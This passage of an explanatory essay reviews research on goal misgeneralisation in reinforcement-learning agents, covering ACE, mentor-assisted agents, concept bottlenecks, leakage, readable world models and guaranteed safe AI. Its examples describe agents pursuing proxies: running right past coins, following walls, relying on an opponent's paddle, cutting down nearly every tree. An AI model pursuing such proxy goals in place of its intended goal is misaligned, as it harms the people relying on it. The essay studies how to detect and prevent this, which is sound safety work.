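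After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels with coins in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two estimates of the reward. One was high at the right-hand end of the level and the other at the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one example image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in these levels, using the coin estimate as its reward.

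The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two estimates, without asking anyone, got it in 65.42%. In one level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

This is real progress, but the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates it. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained on those levels with the true reward, so it is unclear how many misses came from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and pits. The developers also have a stake in the result, since ACE is proprietary and Armstrong works for Aligned AI, the company that developed it. The paper does not explain how ACE finds its two estimates. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective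 Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) says more about the principle, which is to learn concepts that agree on the training data but differ on some of the new, unlabelled inputs. Several of its authors work at universities.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) applies a similar idea to classifiers. It trains one network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled examples, and it penalises outputs whose answers on unlabelled examples can be predicted from each other. It then uses a little extra information to choose one output. The tests included photographs of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. In the kitchen example, if "full" and "ringing" also coincide in all the unlabelled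 cups, nothing in the training pushes the algorithm to find both interpretations.

People can choose among many readings with little effort, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can in principle pick one out of 1,024. Making sure the right reading is among them is harder. Shah and colleagues discuss a more cautious option, in which the agent keeps every reading that fits its training and defers to people whenever those readings conflict. But an agent that acts alone only when all the readings agree may hardly ever do so, and if it averages them instead, its behavior depends on how much weight each starts with.

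This approach is easier to apply to a world-model agent that has a separate reward model. Designers could train several reward models on the same latent states, search for rollouts that the models score differently, and ask people about those rollouts. But the reward models would all miss any distinction the encoder has discarded.

### Asking an expert

An agent could also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a CoinRun agent that had learned to go right. The agent could let an expert, a second agent trained with coins in random places, choose its next move. It did this whenever a measure of uncertainty or unfamiliarity crossed a threshold. Five of the measures were based on how sure the agent was of its next action. Two others came from an anomaly detector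 that examined either the image or the agent's internal representation.

Across 1,000 levels, all of these methods beat never asking, but asking at random moments worked better than the five action measures and about as well as the anomaly detector. With the action measures, the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, because an agent that aims to go right has no reason to be unsure there.

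Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to choose when to request help from an expert. This method isn't practical, but it shows what information was available. The controller that received the image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that received only the agent's internal code requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It seemed to request help near ledges, where an expert's jump is useful whether or not there is a coin.

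Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's code does not represent the coin. If so, the agent may have failed in CoinRun because it lacked the concept of the coin, rather than because it recognised the coin and aimed elsewhere. The evidence is indirect because the code came from the network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers could still register the coin. A probe for the coin would test this more directly. A world model that reconstructs images is more likely to encode a misplaced coin, which might make asking for help work better, but Trinh and colleagues did not test one.

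### Reading the policy

If designers could read an agent's policy, they could find a proxy without needing a situation where it differs from the goal. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action. One agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square while avoiding lava. The goal and the lava were always in the same places, and the agent succeeded every time. But its tree had no rule for moving towards the goal, only rules for keeping an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and for not stepping into lava.

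Marton then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as one might have expected from its tree. A new tree trained on randomised grids included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the examples shown. Marton calls the original failure goal misgeneralisation, but by Shah and colleagues' standard it is a less clear case than CoinRun, because an agent that gets stuck is not obviously competent. The example still shows that a person can predict a failure from the policy alone.

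The tree must be the policy that runs. People often train a neural network and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree may behave quite differently from the network. On a pendulum task, a network scored −191 on average and a tree fitted to it scored −854, so someone reading that tree would learn little about the network. Marton's directly trained tree scored −323. However, a directly trained tree can still perform much worse than a network. On a lunar landing task, the tree scored −57 and the network scored 241.

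The grid agent's tree was readable partly because its inputs were already human concepts, such as "lava ahead". A tree that chose actions from a latent state would branch on conditions such as whether the 17th number in that state exceeds 0.4. Designers would have to find out what that number represents before they could learn anything about the goal from the tree.

### What a clean test record shows

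Suppose the designers test the robot on n cups, drawn independently from some distribution, and it never fails. If its true failure rate on that distribution is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper bound is close to 3/n, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

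The bound applies only to the distribution the cups came from. If a robot fails on every distinguishing cup and on no others, its chance of passing all 300 trials depends on how common distinguishing cups are in the test distribution.

| Distinguishing share in the tests | Chance of passing 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

If the goal and the proxy differ on 90% of the cups in use, the same robot fails on 90% of them. A single trial with a paper cup would have been more informative than all 300, and running more trials of the same kind can't make up for its absence. If a CoinRun agent passed 50,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, its failure rate on such levels would almost certainly be below 0.01%, but we still wouldn't know whether it had learned to pursue the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

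The trials must also be independent. Three hundred camera frames from ten pourings count as ten trials at most. An agent's behaviour can also change which situations it meets. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly as they became scarce. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. Tests on the forests the clumsy agent left would not have included the nearly bare ones the skilled agent created.

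### Proxies nobody has thought of

Regret-based training can find levels where the goal and proxy differ without anyone specifying the proxy, but only among the levels it can generate. In the maze experiments, the generator's designers had made the cheese's position adjustable. ACCEL succeeded even when the original training distribution contained no such mazes, as long as its edits could move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. If the designers of a kitchen simulator never model how paper muffles sound, an adversary can't select a cup that is full and silent, because the simulator can't generate one.

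Language models may be able to suggest cases that designers have missed. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo recorded runs of a maze agent and asked how the agent's training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the response included the flaw that the training could not distinguish the cheese from its location. The responses also listed other possible flaws, which the researchers did not pursue. The result is encouraging, but the maze was already a published example of the problem, so GPT-4's training data may have included descriptions of it.

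They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of these runs, and trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward. The experiment covered ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear in the original mazes, and the agent's performance on new mazes improved for seven of them. It did not improve when the cheese had always been in the corner. The reward model could penalise going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the agent never trained with the new reward in such a maze, so it never received that penalty.

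Shah and colleagues point out that every training environment has many features that never change. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, even though she would prefer a video call. Nobody would have thought to list the absence of a pandemic as a feature of the training data.

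Even a complete list of features would take a long time to test. If 30 features never vary in training, changing one at a time takes 30 kinds of test, and changing every pair takes another 435. If each feature has two values, testing every combination takes about a billion. Pairs matter because a proxy may fail only when two things change together. In the AnyGoal tasks, for example, new combinations of familiar positions and actions could cause failures. Shah and colleagues propose measuring what fraction of these fixed features lead to goal misgeneralisation when varied. This would let designers estimate how common the problem is among the features they can name.

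## Building human concepts into the model

A test can vary only the features its designers thought to name. Designers who can name the features that matter can also try to build those concepts into the model instead of looking for them afterwards. They might label the concepts during training, train the model to match people's judgments of which things are alike, or construct a world model that people can read.

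### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts and then makes its decision from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the idea its modern form. One network, g, turns the input x into concept predictions, and a second, f, turns those into an answer. In the kitchen, g might output the water level, the tap opening and the position of the cup, and f would choose an action. Designers can train the two together by minimising

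L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where y is the correct answer, cⱼ is the label for concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. They can also train g first and then f on its outputs, or train f separately on the true labels.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts, and on knee x-rays, using ten clinical signs.

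| Training | Birds misidentified | Error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Both networks together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Concepts first, then the decision | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Separately, on true labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between two and seven percentage points. With the bottleneck, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that one value, and the grade changes accordingly. Training on concept labels also made the concepts easier to find. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes fitted afterwards to the model trained without concept labels got 9% wrong.

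### How a concept leaks other information

Suppose the robot's only named concept is "full", but its task is to put red cups on the left shelf and blue cups on the right. The encoder might produce these values:

| Cup | Predicted probability of "full" |
|---|---|
| Red, full | 0.99 |
| Blue, full | 0.90 |
| Red, not full | 0.10 |
| Blue, not full | 0.01 |

Every prediction is right when rounded to yes or no, so the concept's accuracy is 100%. But the exact value also reveals the colour, which f can use to sort the cups perfectly, an effect called leakage.

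Training both networks together encourages leakage. With the four cups equally common, the values above have an average concept loss (cross-entropy) of 0.058, while knowing the colour lowers the task loss by ln 2, or about 0.69. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ exceeds about 12. If the encoder uses 0.999 and 0.99 for the full cups, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the others, λ has to exceed 125. Increasing λ shrinks the differences between values that encode the colour, but the smaller differences reveal the colour just as well.

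Leakage also makes it harder to correct a model's concepts. The usual way to mark a concept as present is to set its value to the 95th percentile of the values seen in the data, which is 0.99 in this example. Setting "full" to 0.99 for a blue cup would also signal to the robot that the cup is red.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaks about the task, like this one, from leaks about other named concepts, which may help a model correct its own errors. Neither kind requires joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then predicted from those two values whether the digit was odd or even. The true labels were always "no", so predictions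 based on them would have been only 50% accurate. The second network reached 69% because how much a digit resembles a 4 or a 5 helps identify which digit it is.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding a spare unit to capture what the labelled concepts missed. Their task depended on three independent concepts, and they labelled only two. The spare unit did not reliably learn the third, and the labelled units still carried information about concepts other than their own. Rounding every value to yes or no would stop the leak in the cup example, but enough yes-or-no concepts, even meaningless ones, can together reveal a good deal about the input.

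### Bottlenecks for agents

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Atari agents that list the objects on the screen, compute relations such as distance, and choose a move with a decision tree. These agents have no explicit world model. On nine games they did at least as well as ordinary deep agents, although the researchers gave them extra rewards on some games.

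In Pong, the tree showed that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, as other Pong agents have. Heat maps of an ordinary agent's attention had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent could play even when the opponent was invisible.

The agent used the paddle even though the ball's position was on the list all along, so the bottleneck did not prevent the mistake. It did make the mistake visible and easy to forbid, for someone who recognised it as a mistake. The agents also got their objects from the console's memory, which is easier than getting them from images. A list of objects is a poor description of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

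Someone has to choose the list. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice for agents without a world model. Two situations with the same concept values get the same action, which is harmful if they call for different ones. Let ε be the largest difference in the value of any action between two situations that the concepts fail to separate. The best policy that uses only those concepts then falls short of the optimum by at most

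2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε. That is far too loose to guarantee safety, but a smaller ε is still a sensible reason to prefer one list over another.

In their experiments, having too few concepts or inaccurate concept predictors limited the agent's performance. On CartPole, with scores scaled from 0 to 100, the agent scored at most 38 with two concepts and at most 43 with concept predictors that were 85% accurate. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, it could reach 77. In Pong and in a simulation of insulin dosing, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal performance. The concept selection uses action values from an agent already trained on the task, so, as with bisimulation, it can drop a concept that only a later task needs.

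*Prism* (2026) reports that a bottleneck did not measurably weaken agents that play Go. It also shows that how often an agent uses a concept is a poor guide to how much the agent's success depends on it. Replacing the agent's moves with random ones whenever its most common concept was active, in 33% of positions, lowered its win rate by 9 points. Doing the same for a concept active in 15% of positions lowered it by 48 points, from 100% to 52%.

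The closest work on world-model agents is a doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which puts a concept layer into DreamerV3. The layer gives each named concept its own vector and adds one unnamed vector for everything else. The prediction networks and the policy receive all of them. The loss is

L = L_Dreamer + β₁ L_concept + β₂ L_orth

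where L_orth penalises overlap between the unnamed vector and the named ones, measured by their inner product.

After training on recordings of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, the model identified its concepts with 91.9% accuracy. Most of the concepts were about whether a given object was in the scene, so the figure is hard to judge without knowing how common each object was. For an object present in one scene in ten, always answering "absent" scores 90%. When the researchers changed which object the arm had to grasp, or put something in its path, the model with named concepts adapted faster than versions with the same layer but no labels. When they only moved the object, all versions adapted about equally well. The comparisons didn't include plain DreamerV3, so they don't measure how the bottleneck affects performance.

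The overlap penalty also doesn't stop the unnamed vector from encoding a named concept. If the level is ℓ, a named vector (ℓ, 0) and an unnamed vector (0, ℓ) have an inner product of zero, yet both contain the level. A policy could ignore the named copy, and correcting that copy would then have no effect on the policy's actions.

### Teaching a model what people find alike

People can often see that two things belong together without being able to name what they share. In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that fits least, which amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair. A model with codes z₁, z₂ and z₃ can make the same choice with probability

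P(3 is the odd one out) = exp(z₁·z₂) / [exp(z₁·z₂) + exp(z₁·z₃) + exp(z₂·z₃)]

and training raises the probability of whatever the person chose.

A model might be asked to pick the odd one out from pictures of a full glass, a full mug and an empty glass. If its similarity is 2 for the two glasses, 1 for the two full vessels, and 0 for the mug and the empty glass, it picks the mug 67% of the time and the empty glass 24%. Someone thinking about filling cups would pick the empty glass, and training the model on that answer would make the two full vessels more similar in the model. But someone thinking about where to store them would pick the mug, so training on such answers teaches the model fullness only if the people giving them have fullness in mind.

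*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, Nature, 2025) applied this at scale, starting from about 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices. These covered too few pictures to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers first fitted a small add-on to a frozen image model until its choices resembled people's. They then used this adjusted model to generate millions of choices about a much larger set of pictures, and fine-tuned other image models on those choices. The fine-tuned models agreed better with people, including on broad distinctions, such as animal versus vehicle, that ordinary image models capture poorly. They also learned categories better from a few examples and handled unfamiliar kinds of image better.

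All of those tests were on images, with no agent involved. A planner that ranks futures by distance between codes might also benefit, and someone could replace DINO-WM's pretrained image encoder with a human-aligned one. But the swap might not help, because a code that follows people's everyday sense of similarity could place a full cup and a nearly full one so close together that the planner would struggle to distinguish them.

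Andreea Bobu and her colleagues have applied the idea to robots. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches a robot arm one feature at a time, such as how close it is to a laptop. The person starts the arm where the feature is strong and guides it by hand to where the feature is weak, and a network learns a quantity that decreases along that path. The robot then learns how much the person cares about each feature. In *SIRL* (2023), people see three robot movements and choose the two most alike, which is the odd-one-out task applied to behaviour. The arm in the 2022 work planned its movements using a known model of how it moves, so the work tests human features in a planning agent but not in one with a learned world model.

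### A world model that people can read

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* imagines tools that let people read and edit everything in an agent's world model but nothing else, so its plans and goals would stay opaque. The essay argues that this would be enough for alignment, because people could find the concept they care about and aim an agent at it. They could fine-tune the existing agent towards that concept. They could also discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it, which would remove any goals the old agent had picked up, or write a search procedure by hand to plan over the model.

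The essay gives two reasons for optimism about reading the world model. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners converge on the same concepts. The second is that many parts of an agent have to draw on the world model, so its contents should be in a consistent format, and anyone who works out that format can read all of them. The essay acknowledges that the evidence from language models is mixed. After researchers edited one language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome.

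One reader objected that two agents with the same ontology and different purposes would behave very differently. The author agreed that knowing what a paperclip is does not make anyone want paperclips, but answered that the aim was to build a new goal from the concepts. That reply is fair, but a readable concept of fullness only gives designers a correct reward, and goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. A new policy trained on imagined cups that always ring could still learn to seek the note. To prevent this, the designers would have to use their editing tools to imagine silent cups as well, or plan by explicit search so that there is no learned policy to misgeneralise.

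A second reader pointed out that a world model may contain several variables that each roughly match a human concept, and training determines which ones it has. If so, examining the model after training may be too late, and designers would need to influence how it learns.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter use for a readable model. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the agent meets the specification in that model. The agent can remain a black box.

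The proof is only as good as the model. Suppose the verifier shows that, in the model, the chance of a scald over H steps is at most ε, and that at each step no event's real probability differs from the modelled one by more than δ. The real chance is then at most

ε + Hδ

If ε and δ are both 0.1% and H = 100, proving that the agent has at most a 0.1% chance of violating the specification in the model guarantees only that the chance is at most 10.1% in reality. If the model has no variable for a child's hand, the specification cannot mention the hand, so even a correct proof does not rule out the agent scalding it.

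Pieces of such a world model exist for small systems. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) aim for latent states that a safety monitor or a formal verifier could use. They reserve part of the latent state for physical quantities such as position and speed, and train it on rough estimates like those from a noisy sensor. Equations of a known form predict how these quantities change, and training estimates unknown constants such as mass. Whatever the equations leave out, such as a moving object in the background, goes into a separate visual part of the latent state, whose variables have no names. They tested this on CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and a small self-driving car. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) similarly recommends combining exact labels, ranges and weaker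 constraints, depending on which the data include.

As of 2026, guaranteed safe AI is still more a research programme than a method that developers of general-purpose agents can use. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme on it, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. Nobody seems to have made all three parts work together yet for a capable agent in an open environment such as a home. Better theorem provers would help with the verifier, but they can't provide the missing variable for the hand.

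### The price of a fixed vocabulary

Every method that relies on named concepts has to deal with the information the names leave out. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured what happens when a model has to do without that information. They added a penalty that pulls the value of each yes-or-no concept towards 3 when the label is yes and −3 when it is no. In the shelf example, this would push red and blue full cups towards the same value. They withheld some useful features from the list of concepts, then measured how much the code still revealed about each one, as a share of the uncertainty about that feature.

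| Task | Accuracy, usual bottleneck | Accuracy, strict bottleneck | Leak, usual | Leak, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object (MPI3D) | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Shape of an object (Shapes3D) | 100% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Bird species | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Animals | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

In the two shape tasks, the named concepts were of little use for predicting the answer, so nearly all of the usual model's success came from information it was not supposed to have. On everyday images, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and hardly reduced the leak. Even a small leak can matter a lot. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, accuracy stayed at 100% although the measured leak fell to 2.5%.

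Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the lost accuracy a defect, because it shows that the model has stopped relying on things outside its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that nobody will use a model that gives up so much accuracy. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. Adding 500 unnamed units raised this to 73.3%, and the named concepts were about as accurate as before.

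He calls the extra information benign if it is separate from the named concepts, so that correcting a concept doesn't change it. To encourage this, he adds a loss term that penalizes wrong answers when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. With this term, the model with 500 unnamed units responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 without the term. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random start matched on 4.5.

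This is good evidence that a model can use unnamed information and still respond to corrections to its named concepts, but weaker evidence that people can understand its decisions. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of hundreds of small ones, and the 26-point gain had to come from something other than the 22 named concepts. The most important worry for an agent's goal is that the extra units may learn a spurious shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this worry legitimate but common to all neural networks, and sets it aside.

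An unnamed channel in the kitchen robot's model might carry information about the child's hand, which the designers forgot to name, or about the note. Either could improve performance in training. Switching the channel off would show how much the robot depends on it, but the designers would still need probes, edits and tests with paper cups to find out what it contains.
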